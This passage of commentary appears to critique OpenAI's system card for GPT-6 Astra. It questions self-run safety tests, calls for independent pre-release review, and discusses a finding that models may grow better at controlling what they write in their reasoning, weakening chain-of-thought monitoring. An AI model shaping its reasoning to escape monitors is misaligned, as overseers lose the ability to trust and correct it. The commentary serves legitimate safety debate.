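*GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the launch, objects that tests of everyday tasks can't support general claims about a model's alignment, and makes the same complaint about Anthropic. TNW (2026), a technology news site, noted that when the model came out, nobody outside OpenAI had reproduced the launch figures, and that OpenAI had compared Astra with its own earlier model, not with its competitors' latest ones. A comparison with Sol can show that Astra is safer than Sol under the same conditions,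 but the framework required a judgement about whether Astra was safe enough given that it is also much better at breaking into computers.

OpenAI made that judgement about its own product. It deserves credit for publishing the finding about monitoring, since the finding is embarrassing and other developers can learn from it. But when a company has written the rules, built the safeguards and chosen the tests, somebody else needs to check its conclusion, especially when a lot of money depends on the answer. Independent reviewers would need to see the evidence before the release, when a bad result could still change the decision.

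OpenAI says that monitoring can't replace good alignment as models become more capable, and that it needs ways to examine a model's alignment that don't rely on reading its reasoning. If later models get even better at controlling what they write in their reasoning, developers will learn less from reading it at a time when they need more information about the models. A company that kept the same standard for release would then have to hold back a model that looked safer on most of its tests.
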